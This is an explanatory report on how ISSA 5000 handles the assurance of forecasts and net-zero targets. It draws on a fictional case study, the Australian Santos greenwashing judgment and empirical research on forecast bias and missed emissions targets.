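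The rule addresses a weakness in testing assumptions one at a time, as American assurers do under AT 301. An assurer who approved each of the delivery company's three low values separately would have approved a forecast that was very unlikely to come true.

However, paragraph 179 does not specify how much bias is too much. Two low assumptions out of five might be a coincidence, and a company can always argue that its favourable choices reflect good management. One remedy would be to ask the company to publish the result using middle values beside its own, so that readers can see the 3,800-tonne difference. ISSA 5000 does not require this comparison, although the criteria might.

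The assurer must also ask management to state in writing whether it believes that the significant assumptions behind its forward-looking information are appropriate (165(d)), and must compare important statements of this kind with the other evidence (167). If management will not confirm that it prepared the information properly or provided everything relevant, the assurer must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw (170). If management refuses only to give the statement about its assumptions, the assurer must discuss the refusal, reconsider management's integrity and take "appropriate actions" (169). That refusal seems a serious enough warning to justify a firmer rule.

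### What the assurer does and does not ask about a target

ISSA 5000 treats targets and strategies separately from forecasts. Under paragraph A452, the assurer does not have to obtain evidence or reach a conclusion on whether the company will achieve its target. The IAASB added this explanation after its consultation.

The assurer can still check much about the present. For reasonable assurance, A453R lists two kinds of procedure. One is to consider, from general knowledge and experience, whether there is reason to think the information is clearly unrealistic. The other is to read board minutes and business reports to see whether management intends to follow its strategy and is able to, whether the target exists, or whether it has a reasonable basis. For both levels of assurance, A244 suggests similar checks of intention, existence and reasonable basis.

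That "or" matters because a board minute that reads "The board adopted a target of net zero by 2030" proves that the target exists, and may be good evidence that the directors mean it, but is no evidence that the company can replace its vans in time. An assurer who checked only the minute would have checked little more than whether the company had reported its own target correctly.

The delivery company's transition plan illustrates the more demanding approach. The company intends to replace 3,000 diesel vans by the end of 2029, but the assurer finds that the approved budget pays for only 400 a year, or 1,200 over the three years from 2027 to 2029. The assurer can identify this shortfall from the current budget without predicting anything, and it bears directly on whether the company can carry out its plan.

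The assurer's response depends on what the company has told its readers. If the report describes the plan as fully funded, that statement is already wrong, and the assurer should treat it as a misstatement. If the report makes clear that the company has yet to find the money for 1,800 vans, investors have the information they need, and the assurer may have no objection even though the target looks doubtful. An assurer can accept a very ambitious target, provided the company is candid about the obstacles to meeting it.

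The weak point is that the procedures in A453R are optional. The paragraph is guidance on what an assurer's work "may include", and it does not apply to limited assurance. Under ISAE 3400, by contrast, an assurer must refuse or withdraw when assumptions are clearly unrealistic. An assurer under ISSA 5000 who believed a target was absurd could still act on that belief, because the engagement must not mislead readers (80(b)) and because a possible material misstatement calls for further work. But ISSA 5000 does not require an assurer giving limited assurance to look for absurd targets.

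Before the standard was final, KPMG pointed out that long-range targets need their own rules because companies often plan most of their action for the last years before the deadline, and nobody can test those plans yet. Success may also depend on governments or on inventions that do not yet exist. KPMG suggested borrowing from the auditing standard on whether a company can stay in business, which has tests for management's plans. It also suggested that the assurer alert readers when a company's process for producing its information is unfit for purpose.

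### One conclusion, with a section on limitations

An ISAE 3400 report contains a firm conclusion about the arithmetic of a forecast and a weaker one about its assumptions. Under ISSA 5000, the assurer gives a single conclusion on all the information, including any forecasts. That conclusion is a positive opinion at the reasonable level of assurance and a double negative at the limited level. Readers of a limited assurance report therefore get less assurance about a forecast's arithmetic than they would under ISAE 3400.

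ISSA 5000 also allows an assurer who finds a bad assumption to give a qualified conclusion, which ISAE 3400 does not. This suits a report with hundreds of disclosures, because an unsupported emissions forecast does not make last year's accident figures wrong.

Where relevant, the assurance report must contain a section called "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information" (190(g)). In it, the assurer describes significant limits on how precisely anyone can measure or evaluate the subject, including limits that affect forward-looking information. The suggested wording in A560 closely follows ISAE 3400's standard warnings about forecasts, ranges and projections.

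During the consultation, respondents asked for model reports showing how to write this section. The IAASB declined to include any in the standard, because the section should fit the circumstances of each engagement and assurers might just copy the examples. It suggested that examples belonged in supporting material, and a year later its staff published some. One of the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) is a limited assurance report on a fictional company with a climate transition plan. Its warning about the plan repeats A560 almost word for word, with a blank for the plan's purpose, so assurers could easily copy it.

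The wording also fits transition plans poorly. The assurer warns readers that the plan includes hypothetical assumptions about future events and management's own actions, which are "not necessarily expected to occur". This makes sense for a projection of what would happen if every depot had a new grid connection, but a transition plan is supposed to set out what the company intends to do. The warning misdescribes the plan if the delivery company expects to buy the vans. If it doesn't, readers need to learn that from the company rather than from a standard warning in the assurer's report.

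The same model report contains a paragraph that is more informative than a general statement about uncertainty because it identifies a specific threat. The fictional company may not survive as a business, and the assurer draws attention to this because it could affect the assumptions behind a particular piece of forward-looking information. This is an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that points readers to something the company has already disclosed without changing the assurer's conclusion (199). An assurer may not use one in place of a qualified or adverse conclusion (A582).

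The summary of the work performed (190(i)) is probably the part of a limited assurance report most worth reading. Since 146L does not specify a test of assumptions, readers can learn only from this summary whether the assurer carried one out. The assurer may also list procedures that it did not perform but that reasonable assurance would normally have included (A563L). The IAASB's staff left the details of this summary out of their model reports, again to discourage copying, so assurers have no example of how to say whether they tested the assumptions behind a transition plan.

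### What the consultation changed

The IAASB published its draft on 2 August 2023 and took comments until 1 December. It received 143 responses, and another 36 people or organisations completed a survey. All 18 board members voted for the final standard. The board had brought it forward from December to September 2024 because several jurisdictions were already introducing compulsory assurance.

The main dispute about forward-looking information was whether to treat it together with estimates. The board put them in one section because a company has to apply the criteria properly in both cases, however uncertain the subject is. Most respondents agreed but wanted more explanation and examples. KPMG disagreed, arguing in effect that an assurer can often recalculate last year's emissions from contractors' vans but may be unable to produce a meaningful range for something decades away. It wanted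 separate rules immediately and eventually a separate standard.

The board kept the joint section and made several additions:

- The assurer must find out how the company chooses its methods, assumptions and data, and how it decides to change them (117(c)).
- New guidance covers the assurer's use of an independent estimate or range for forward-looking information.
- The guidance now makes clear that the assurer need not judge whether the company will achieve its targets (A452).
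- The section on inherent limitations expressly extends to forward-looking information (190(g)).

KPMG had pointed out that only the draft's rule for limited assurance explicitly required a check that the company had applied its criteria properly to forward-looking information. The final standard also adds this check for reasonable assurance, in paragraph 146R(a).

Of the four additions, only 117(c) gives the assurer more to investigate. The new guidance on ranges helps those who choose to use ranges, while the other two additions mainly clarify what readers should not expect. The additions were a reasonable response to people who asked for clarity, but they did little for those who wanted tougher checks on assumptions.

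KPMG had a good case for separate rules on distant targets. Applying the same tests to estimates and forecasts works well enough for next year's emissions, because a one-year forecast resembles an estimate. Those tests fit a 2040 target badly, and the guidance written specifically for targets is mostly optional.

### When the standard takes effect, and where

ISSA 5000 applies to information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and to information as at a specific date on or after that day. Assurers may adopt it earlier. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first mandatory period is therefore 2027, which the company will normally report on in 2028. A report on 2026 published in early 2027 will be assured under ISSA 5000 only if the assurer adopts it early or local rules require it. The IAASB expected engagements covering only a single date to be narrower in scope.

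On the same day, ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3410, the international standard for assurance on greenhouse gas statements. Respondents had found it hard to tell which standard would apply to emissions figures inside a larger report, and the board concluded that such figures were no longer really distinct from a separate greenhouse gas statement.

The IAASB cannot impose its standards, so their use depends on national regulators and standard-setters. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants approved ISSA 5000 in March 2025 and issued it that June with the international effective date. Other jurisdictions can do the same, start sooner, or base their own standard on it. Where local law differs, an assurer who follows it may claim compliance with ISSA 5000 only after also meeting all of the standard's relevant requirements. Two reports from different countries may therefore both describe a net-zero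 target as assured even though the assurers followed different rules.

According to the IAASB, assurers who are not accountants may use ISSA 5000 if they meet its requirements on ethics and quality management, or others that an appropriate authority considers at least as demanding. This could matter for statements about the future, since an engineer may be a better judge than an accountant of whether 3,000 electric vans can run from the existing depots. KPMG doubted that the standard was really open to non-accountants, because few people outside the accounting profession already work under rules that would qualify. It feared that they would find the requirements too hard to meet and use other assurance frameworks instead.

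## A net-zero target checked by an assurer and another tested in court

Assurers have little experience of applying ISSA 5000 to a net-zero target because the standard is only now taking effect. In March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ) published a worked example in *Demystifying the assurance of estimates and forward-looking information*. It follows an assurer's work on ABC plc, a fictional multinational that makes hygiene, nutrition and home products. In February 2026, an Australian judge decided whether the gas company Santos had reasonable grounds for announcing that it would reach net zero by 2040.

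### What ABC plc has promised

ABC has committed to eliminating all its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions by 2030. Scope 1 covers its own emissions, for example from gas boilers in its factories, and Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys. The target excludes Scope 3, which is probably the largest part of a packaged-goods maker's emissions. ABC measures progress from 2016, when it emitted the equivalent of 2.10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

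ACCA and CA ANZ also call this a "net zero target", although eliminating emissions and reaching net zero are different promises. A company at net zero can still burn gas if it buys enough carbon credits, which represent emissions someone else has avoided or removed. Under IFRS S2, a company with a net target must also disclose its gross target, meaning the emissions it aims for before subtracting credits. ABC's assurer would need to establish early which promise ABC is making, because a plan that is good enough for one may fall far short of the other.

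The choice of measure for Scope 2 matters too. ABC's purchased energy accounted for 1.25 million tonnes of emissions in 2024 based on the average emissions of the local grids, but only 0.20 million tonnes under the "market-based" method, which counts the electricity a company has contracted for. The second figure is lower because ABC gets 80 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. ACCA and CA ANZ do not specify which figure ABC's target uses. ABC is already close to zero on the market-based measure, but on the grid-average measure it is very unlikely to reach zero by 2030 unless the grids themselves become clean.

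### Six risks and how the assurer checks them

The assurer first lists ways ABC's disclosure about its target could contain a material misstatement. Investors and regulators rely heavily on this target, so the assurer tolerates only small errors in it. For limited assurance, the assurer responds to risks in the disclosure as a whole, while reasonable assurance also requires testing the separate claims within it, such as the claim that the 2016 figure includes every factory.

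| Risk | Limited assurance | Added for reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions are unsupported | Ask managers about them, check that ABC discloses them, and consider whether they look reasonable given its size and past emissions | Read the models and analyses behind them, and develop an independent estimate or range |
| The method is unsuitable or inconsistent | Check that ABC explains its method, uses it throughout the business and explains any changes | Recalculate parts of the path to 2030 and test the reasons for any changes |
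| The 2016 baseline is wrong or incomplete | Check the year, boundaries and measurement basis, and learn how ABC collected the data | Trace selected figures to their source records and consider the controls over them |
| ABC describes planned actions as done | Check that the wording separates finished actions from plans | Inspect approvals and contracts for selected actions |
| Managers are biased | Consider whether ABC gives due space to obstacles as well as successes | Look for optimistic assumptions and missing constraints, and try out alternatives |
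| ABC does not disclose the uncertainty | Check that ABC states it prominently and does not imply that success is guaranteed | Check that the assumptions, method and conclusions all reflect it |

ACCA and CA ANZ add a seventh risk, that the disclosure contradicts something else in ABC's reports.

The left-hand column goes further on **assumptions** than ISSA 5000, which does not specify a test of assumptions for limited assurance (146L). But ACCA and CA ANZ warn that their suggested procedures are illustrations and not a required minimum, so a reader of a limited assurance report can't assume that the assurer asked about the assumptions.

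Questioning managers also produces weak evidence. ACCA and CA ANZ rank direct observation as the strongest kind of evidence, followed by documents from independent outsiders, internal records, analysis and recalculation, and finally management's word. If an assurer questions ABC's managers about their assumptions and then obtains a written statement that they consider those assumptions appropriate, both pieces of evidence are of the weakest kind. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would read the engineering study for the new boilers and might discover that the local grid cannot supply them until 2031.

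A change in a company's method for calculating emissions can change the reported trend even when nothing changes in its factories. In 2024 ABC stopped using a type of renewable electricity certificate, and its reported Scope 2 emissions rose by 15 percent as a result. An investor who compared 2024 with 2023 without knowing this would conclude that ABC's performance had worsened.

A wrong **baseline** does less harm to a net-zero target than to a partial one, because the target is zero whatever ABC emitted in 2016. It still distorts the progress ABC reports. If ABC now emits 0.90 million tonnes, it would report a 57 percent cut from a baseline of 2.10 million tonnes, but the actual cut would be only 50 percent if the true figure for 2016 was 1.80 million. For a partial target, such as a 30 percent cut, a baseline that is too high also makes the target easier to meet.

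The easiest of the six questions to answer is whether ABC has done what it describes as **done**. If ABC says it has signed a contract for solar power, the assurer can ask to see it. At the limited level, however, the suggested check mainly covers ABC's wording, so a company that separated "completed" from "planned" actions could pass even if it put several of them in the wrong list.

Assessing bias and uncertainty takes more judgment. To test for bias in a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer puts less favourable assumptions to management and considers whether the original ones still look reasonable. ACCA and CA ANZ do not say how much less favourable these should be, so two careful assurers could reach different conclusions.

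### An investment that nobody has approved

ABC's managers present their path to 2030 as achievable. The assurer notices that parts of it depend on spending the company has not yet approved and on technology that may not be ready, and so challenges management to explain how far the target depends on future investment decisions and to be more open about the uncertainty.

The assurer does not ask ABC to approve the money or abandon the target, because assurance does not cover whether ABC will succeed, as ACCA confirms on its case study page.

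The reporting rules support the assurer's request for clearer disclosure. IFRS S2 does not require a company to have a transition plan, but a company that has one must disclose its key assumptions and dependencies, which would include the board's approval of the budget. The company must also disclose how it is paying, and intends to pay, for its planned actions. A related standard, IFRS S1, requires it to explain the judgments and uncertainties that most affect its figures. If an assurer finds that ABC's path depends on unapproved money and that ABC hasn't disclosed this, the assurer can cite a specific rule without having to argue about whether the target is too ambitious.

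An invented calculation shows how much one such dependency can matter. Only the 2016 baseline and the 0.20 million tonnes of Scope 2 emissions below come from the case study. Suppose ABC still emits 0.90 million tonnes and plans to eliminate these emissions by buying only renewable electricity, using energy more efficiently, and replacing gas boilers with electric ones at five factories, each of which emits 0.11 million tonnes. It intends to convert one factory a year and finish the last at the end of 2029. If the board approves the boiler funding two years late, ABC will have converted only three factories by the start of 2030 and will finish the fourth at the end of that year.

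| Savings in 2030 (million tonnes) | Approval on time | Approval two years late |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable electricity | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Electric boilers | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| **Total saved** | **0.90** | **0.68** |
| **Emissions left in 2030** | **0** | **0.22** |

ABC would then have cut its emissions by almost 90 percent since 2016 but missed its target. It could still reach net zero by buying credits for 220,000 tonnes. The figures in the on-time column also depend on how the extra electricity for the electric boilers is generated. If it came from coal or gas, ABC would have moved emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 2 without eliminating them.

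Investors would benefit more from a sentence in ABC's report such as "each year's delay in approving the boilers adds 0.11 million tonnes to our emissions in 2030" than from a paragraph about general uncertainty. The assurer in the case study asks for greater transparency but not for a figure like this, which seems a missed opportunity.

The ACCA and CA ANZ example ends before the assurer's conclusion, so it does not show what happens if ABC refuses to change its wording. Under ISSA 5000, an assurer who considered the omission material would have to give a qualified or adverse conclusion.

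### The claims against Santos

Santos is one of Australia's leading natural gas producers. At an investor day on 1 December 2020, it announced targets to cut its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions by 26 to 30 percent from their 2019–20 financial year level by 2030, and to net zero by 2040. A chart called the Net Zero Roadmap showed how Santos planned to meet these targets. It would expand carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and pumps it underground, and make "blue" hydrogen from natural gas, capturing the carbon dioxide released in the process.

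The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a non-profit group that held shares in Santos, sued the company in August 2021. It argued that Santos had misled investors by describing gas as "clean energy", by describing blue hydrogen as "zero emissions", and by claiming to have a clear and credible plan for its targets. It asked the Federal Court to declare that Santos had broken the law and to issue an injunction, but did not seek damages.

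ACCR had two main objections to the plan, according to the judge, Brigitte Markovic, in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026). The first was that Santos had left out emissions that its own growth would cause, both from new oil and gas after 2025 and from making the hydrogen. The second was that it had relied on unreasonable or undisclosed assumptions. ACCR's barrister told the court that Santos had no "credible and tangible" plan, as reported in AAP's *Santos sold vague plan as carbon blueprint, court told*.

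### The reasonable-grounds test

Under Australian consumer and company law, a statement about the future is misleading if the company that made it had no reasonable grounds for it. If the company produces no evidence of its grounds, the court must treat the statement as misleading. Parliament wrote this rule because an outsider can rarely prove that a company had no good reason for its prediction.

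Santos argued that the rule did not apply. Its barrister, Neil Young, told the court that the company's statements were targets and "not promises or predictions", according to InDaily's *Santos rejects attack on net-zero roadmap* (2024). On this view, Santos had told investors only about a present intention. Markovic disagreed, because Santos had described its roadmap as "realistic" and said it expected to be at net zero by 2040, which in her view told investors where it expected its emissions to be. The judgment therefore gives no support to a company that hopes to avoid scrutiny by calling a prediction a target. The dispute made little practical difference in this case, because Santos accepted that it had implied it had reasonable grounds for choosing its targets.

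The court asks whether, on the day of the statement, the company had facts that would have persuaded a reasonable person, so sincere belief is not enough. Markovic quotes an earlier case about factual claims, in which the judges held that a claim later proving true does not show that there were reasonable grounds for it, since that "may simply be serendipitous". An assurer would reject the careless manager's lucky emissions forecast for the same reason.

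A sound process is not decisive either. Markovic quotes another judge's view that a statement can lack reasonable grounds despite a reasonable process, and can have them despite a poor one. But if qualified and experienced people followed a reasonable process and did their best, a court needs specific evidence before it concludes that they all got it wrong. This considerably helps a company that has kept good records.

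### What the evidence showed

Santos called managers who had worked on carbon storage, hydrogen and sustainability reporting, and ACCR's barristers cross-examined them. Both sides also called experts. Santos's team had developed the 2030 target between May and August 2020, and the board had approved both targets that October.

Four parts of the evidence bear most directly on how much support a distant target needs:

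- **Growth after 2025.** Santos had assumed that its production and emissions would stay flat after 2025, although it was looking for more gas. The judge accepted this as a strategic choice informed by its managers' expertise, according to Clifford Chance's *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* (2026), a law firm's summary.
- **The market for hydrogen.** Santos needed customers for a product that hardly anyone was yet buying. The judge found that it had studied the possible market up to 2040 and had not "merely plucked figures out of the air".
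- **Emissions from making hydrogen.** Ying Luo, who led Santos's hydrogen projects, had estimated how much the company would save by using hydrogen as fuel. Her estimate did not subtract the emissions from producing that hydrogen, because she was assessing Santos's ability to make a "zero emissions" version.
- **Carbon credits as a fallback.** Brett Woods, the executive who oversaw this work, knew in 2020 that voluntary credits cost about 5 to 10 Australian dollars a tonne. If Santos fell two million tonnes short, it could close the gap for 10 to 20 million dollars.

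It matters whether a target is net or gross because credits can be cheap. At those prices, ABC could have covered the 0.22 million tonnes in the invented example for about 1 to 2 million Australian dollars, probably a minor expense for a multinational. A company with access to cheap credits nearly always has some grounds for a net-zero target, even if its engineering plans are weak. According to Clifford Chance, the judge found that Santos had been open enough about its reliance on offsets.

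She rejected every claim, including those about omissions. White & Case's *Australian Federal Court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* reports that she held that long-range targets involve assumptions about outside events and need not rest only on facts that someone can verify today. According to HFW's *It ain't easy proving greenwashing*, calling the roadmap "realistic" did not promise success.

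The result depended largely on what Santos's readers would have understood. The judge assumed these readers were a varied group of investors who were interested in climate change, had no scientific training, and knew that plans for 2040 would change. She wrote that such a reader "would not think that Santos had substantiated a range of future scenarios" or carried out detailed market analysis (*ACCR v Santos*, quoted in Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026).

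By this reasoning, a company can publish a distant target with little analysis behind it and mislead nobody, as long as investors expect little analysis. But evidence the judge cited suggests that some readers expected more. Less than three weeks after the investor day, the head of BW Offshore, a contractor seeking finance for Santos's Barossa gas project, emailed Santos to ask for a meeting. He had approached 20 international lenders, and several of the banks had asked about the project's long-term carbon footprint. The judge cited the email to show that interest in the targets was broad. It also shows that potential lenders still had questions after the investor presentation.

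### The appeal and the new disclosure rules

The judge dismissed the case on 17 February 2026 and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. ACCR appealed a month later. Its co-chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, said the judgment set the bar for climate commitments "well below market and investor expectations" (ACCR, 2026). On 26 August, the two sides agreed to end the appeal, a decision ACCR (2026) described as pragmatic. The judgment therefore stands, but no appeal court has examined its reasoning.

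It also concerns documents that Santos published before Australia made climate reporting compulsory. Large Australian companies now report under AASB S2, the national version of IFRS S2, and must disclose the key assumptions and dependencies of any transition plan. Turnbull and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether courts will be as flexible about these compulsory reports. The law modifies companies' liability for the reports for the first three years, and the ordinary rules return for financial years that start after 31 December 2027.

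The new rules could make omissions harder to defend. Under the principles that Markovic applied, silence is misleading if readers could reasonably expect the company to disclose the missing fact. No rule set out what a voluntary roadmap should contain in 2020, but investors can now expect a report under AASB S2 to include the plan's key assumptions. If a company now counted the emissions saved by burning hydrogen but ignored those from making it, and the difference was material, its silence would probably be harder to defend.

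### What a judge can obtain and what an assurer sees

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and summon witnesses. It also hears from an opponent whose lawyers are paid to find weaknesses. ABC's assurer has no such powers or opposing side to hear from, and sees what ABC, its client, provides. If ABC withholds something important, the assurer can decline to give a conclusion or withdraw, but cannot make anyone produce it.

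An assurer can act earlier than a court. ABC can correct its wording before any investor reads it, whereas Markovic published her reasons more than five years after Santos's investor day. An assurer also returns every year, while a court hears a case only if someone is willing to pay for it. Few shareholder groups can afford a 15-day trial with expert witnesses, and ACCR's costs may discourage others from suing.

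Judges and assurers also look for different faults. Markovic had to decide whether Santos had misled a reasonable investor, and once she found that it had not, she had no reason to order a better explanation. An assurer compares a disclosure with the reporting criteria, and can object to a missing assumption even if many readers would have guessed it. Under AASB S2, Santos's assurer could have asked the company to add one sentence disclosing that its estimated emissions savings from hydrogen fuel left out the emissions from producing the hydrogen.

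However, the public learns far more from a trial than from an assurance engagement. In a judgment of 854 paragraphs, Markovic names the people who prepared the estimates and sets out what they knew and what they left out. An assurer's working papers stay private. If ABC's managers accept the assurer's challenge, investors will read a more cautious description of the 2030 target, but neither the company's report nor the assurer's has to disclose that an earlier draft was more confident.

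## Whether checked forecasts turn out more accurate

Neither ISAE 3400 nor ISSA 5000 comes with evidence that testing a company's assumptions leads to better forecasts. Testing could lead a company to publish a less biased forecast, because it knows an assurer will examine it, or to tell readers more about what the forecast depends on. It could also make readers trust the forecast more, which helps them only if the forecast deserves the extra trust. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and the most direct evidence on bias comes from Canada.

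### Profit forecasts in Canadian share offerings

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), has a reason to forecast high profits. Canadian companies could include a profit forecast in the prospectus, the document that describes the offer to investors. At first, accountants only reviewed these forecasts, but a 1989 regulation required an audit. This was roughly a move from limited to reasonable assurance.

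McConomy (1998), in *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared reviewed forecasts with audited ones. The audited forecasts had significantly less positive bias, which is the tendency to be too high on average. They were also more accurate, meaning closer to the actual profit. Regulators had hoped for this improvement, but it was only marginally significant, so chance could more easily explain it.

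An assurer can remove bias without improving accuracy. Suppose four companies each forecast a profit of €10 million, and an assurer persuades each of them to lower the forecast to €9 million.

| | Actual profit (€ million) | Error with a forecast of 10 | Error with a forecast of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | +5 | +4 |
| Company B | 8 | +2 | +1 |
| Company C | 11 | −1 | −2 |
| Company D | 12 | −2 | −3 |
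| **Average error (bias)** | | **+1** | **0** |
| **Average size of error** | | **2.5** | **2.5** |

The lower forecasts are unbiased, but they still miss by €2.5 million on average because the assurer doesn't know which companies will do well. A fund that buys shares in all four companies benefits because the errors now cancel out, but someone who puts all their savings into Company A is hardly better off.

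In *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, Clarkson (2000) tested whether the choice of auditor affects forecast accuracy. He used one-year profit forecasts from IPOs on the Toronto Stock Exchange and compared clients of the six largest accounting firms, the "Big 6", with other companies. He measured the size of each forecast's error, regardless of direction. In the review period, the choice of auditor made no significant difference after he controlled for business risk. In the audit period, Big 6 clients had smaller errors, and the difference between the two periods was statistically significant.

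One interpretation is that large firms can check forecasts better than small ones but do so only when the rules make them responsible for more. If so, it matters a good deal that ISSA 5000 doesn't specify a test of assumptions for limited assurance.

### Other explanations for the Canadian results

Both studies compare different years, and some years are harder to forecast than others. *Forecast Accuracy and Bias in IPO Prospectuses* (Hsu, Hay and Weil, 2000) found that New Zealand forecasts made in 1987 were less accurate and more optimistic than those from other years. Stock markets crashed that October, which no assurer could have been expected to foresee. Including a year like that on one side of a before-and-after comparison can make a new rule look more or less effective than it is.

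Companies also chose whether to publish a forecast. Clarkson, Dontoh and colleagues (1992), in *The voluntary inclusion of earnings forecasts in IPO prospectuses*, investigated why some Canadian companies included one and others didn't. Once an audit was compulsory, a company with a weak forecast could leave it out. The average published forecast would then improve even if nobody had become better at forecasting. Investors would still gain from seeing fewer bad forecasts, but the audit would have worked by deterring companies rather than correcting their numbers. Big 6 firms may also have become choosier about their clients when their responsibility grew, and Clarkson's controls for business risk may not fully capture that change.

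Profit is also an imperfect measure because managers have some discretion over how they account for it. A forecast can turn out accurate because managers adjusted the accounts to match it. The Lazaridis Institute's *Is better corporate governance beneficial for firms at IPO?*, a summary of later research by McConomy and two colleagues, suggests that investors examine how this discretion affects a company's ability to meet its forecast.

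This may help explain a result that seems to contradict Clarkson's. According to *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts*, companies with "Big 5" auditors issued forecasts that were less precise, had larger errors and were biased downward. A strict auditor makes it harder to manipulate reported profits, so managers may issue low, vague forecasts that they can safely beat. But the study concerns the general quality of a company's auditor, so it does not test whether a dedicated check of the forecast helps.

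Other research on IPOs gives the Canadian findings some support. *The representativeness of management financial forecasts vis‐à‐vis naïve forecasts* reports that overestimates and errors were more extreme at companies without higher-quality auditing. Managers' forecasts were better than naive ones, which apply a mechanical rule to past results, only over shorter periods. Oversight by a company's own directors seems to matter less. *Audit Committee, Underpricing of IPOs, and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* covers 246 IPOs in Québec and reports no significant link between forecast accuracy and having independent, financially expert directors on the audit committee.

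A thorough check therefore probably makes profit forecasts less optimistic, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weaker. The two Canadian studies compare a thorough check with a lighter one, so they can't show what a light check achieves compared with none. A profit forecast for next year is also much easier to check than an emissions target for 2040.

### What happened to climate targets for 2020

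Nobody seems to have compared assured climate targets with unassured ones in the same way. Researchers have first had to find out what happened to the targets, which can be hard.

Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, looked for the outcomes of 1,041 companies' emissions targets that ended in 2020. Their working paper gives these results:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
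|---|---|---|
| Met, according to the company | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Among companies that reported an outcome, 88 percent met their target. Counting the companies that did not report, the success rate would be between 61 percent, if they all missed their targets, and 92 percent, if they all met them. Even the 61 percent is hard to interpret, because some targets may have been easy and pandemic lockdowns cut many companies' emissions in 2020, whatever they had planned.

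*Nature Climate Change* published the study in 2025. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the airline Finnair as an example of a company whose target disappeared. In 2017, Finnair said it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17 percent from 2013 levels by 2020. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention this target but contained two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

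Companies rarely publicized missed targets. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged that the company had not fully met its target, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about the failure. News media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and none of the targets that disappeared.

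Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price or trading volume. Companies that missed targets also didn't suffer significantly from shareholder proposals, hostile media coverage or lower environmental ratings. Investors may not have cared, but many probably didn't know about the missed targets because so little was disclosed. By contrast, new targets got wide media coverage, and environmental rating agencies viewed them favourably.

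Assurers are well placed to reduce this problem. An assurer who returns every year has both reports and can check whether this year's omits a target that was in last year's, which requires no prediction. But the assurer has to still be checking the company's reports when the deadline arrives, because a check made only when the company announces the target can't show what happens to it later.

Shareholders do seem to distinguish between targets when companies announce them. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, the same three researchers (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used generative AI to find 2,417 announcements. Share prices tended to fall, and fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible. The companies whose share prices fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more. This suggests that investors could often identify credible targets and expected them to cost money.

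Assurers could look at a company's growth plans. In *Decarbonization Commitments*, Kacperczyk (2025) found that companies with faster sales growth were more likely to fall behind on their pledges, and advises companies to allow for future growth when they set targets. The activists who sued Santos had accused it of failing to allow for growth. Kacperczyk also found that companies with more distant deadlines were less far behind, but such deadlines usually require less in the early years, so this is weak evidence that they will be met.

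Some evidence links assurance to later emissions, but it concerns checks on past emissions data, not on targets. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) reports that companies with assured data disclose a carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) 9.5 percent higher than their peers, and later reduce it by 3.3 percent. After allowing for assurance, the paper found no evidence that companies with targets under the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks targets against climate goals, cut their future emissions.

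The higher reported figures could mean that assurers find emissions companies had left out, which would improve disclosure. But companies that pay for assurance may be more serious about climate change, and might have cut their emissions anyway.

### How readers interpret assurance

Experiments on the expectation gap have mostly tested whether readers overestimate how closely the assurer examined the information, rather than whether they take assurance of a target as a prediction that it will be met.

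In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use to 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. The disclosure described a five-year reduction target and showed that the company had beaten its target for the current year. Some participants saw a limited assurance report and others a reasonable assurance report. All then rated their confidence that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

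The students had less confidence in limited assurance than in reasonable assurance, so they understood that the two differ. But they were significantly more confident than the auditors with limited assurance, while the two groups did not differ significantly with reasonable assurance. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance report correctly before continuing, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the gap between students and auditors. The gap could be wider in practice, because nobody makes investors read the report.

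The auditors' answers are only a benchmark, and auditors can be wrong about how much their work is worth. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of research on ordinary audits, reports that users usually expect more than auditors can reasonably deliver. For financial forecasts, however, *Assurance provided by auditors' reports on prospective financial information* (Schelluch and Gay, 2006) found that auditors considered the forecasts more reliable than users or preparers did, and thought they bore more responsibility than the other groups attributed to them. Users may be sceptical of forecasts because they have seen so many fail.

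Participants in that study could tell positive from negative assurance, but shareholders' responses suggested that negative assurance on assumptions might confuse people. This is an argument against the two-part conclusion in ISAE 3400.

Assurance can also change what people think of the company. In an experiment with 300 people acting as small investors, Ernst, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Investors’ reactions to CSR reputation and disclosure assurance*, found that assurance improved their view of the company's motives, credibility and social performance. Some of that is reasonable, because good news is more credible when someone has checked it. But an assurer can give a clean report to a company that honestly discloses a terrible record, so readers are wrong to treat assurance itself as a sign of good performance.

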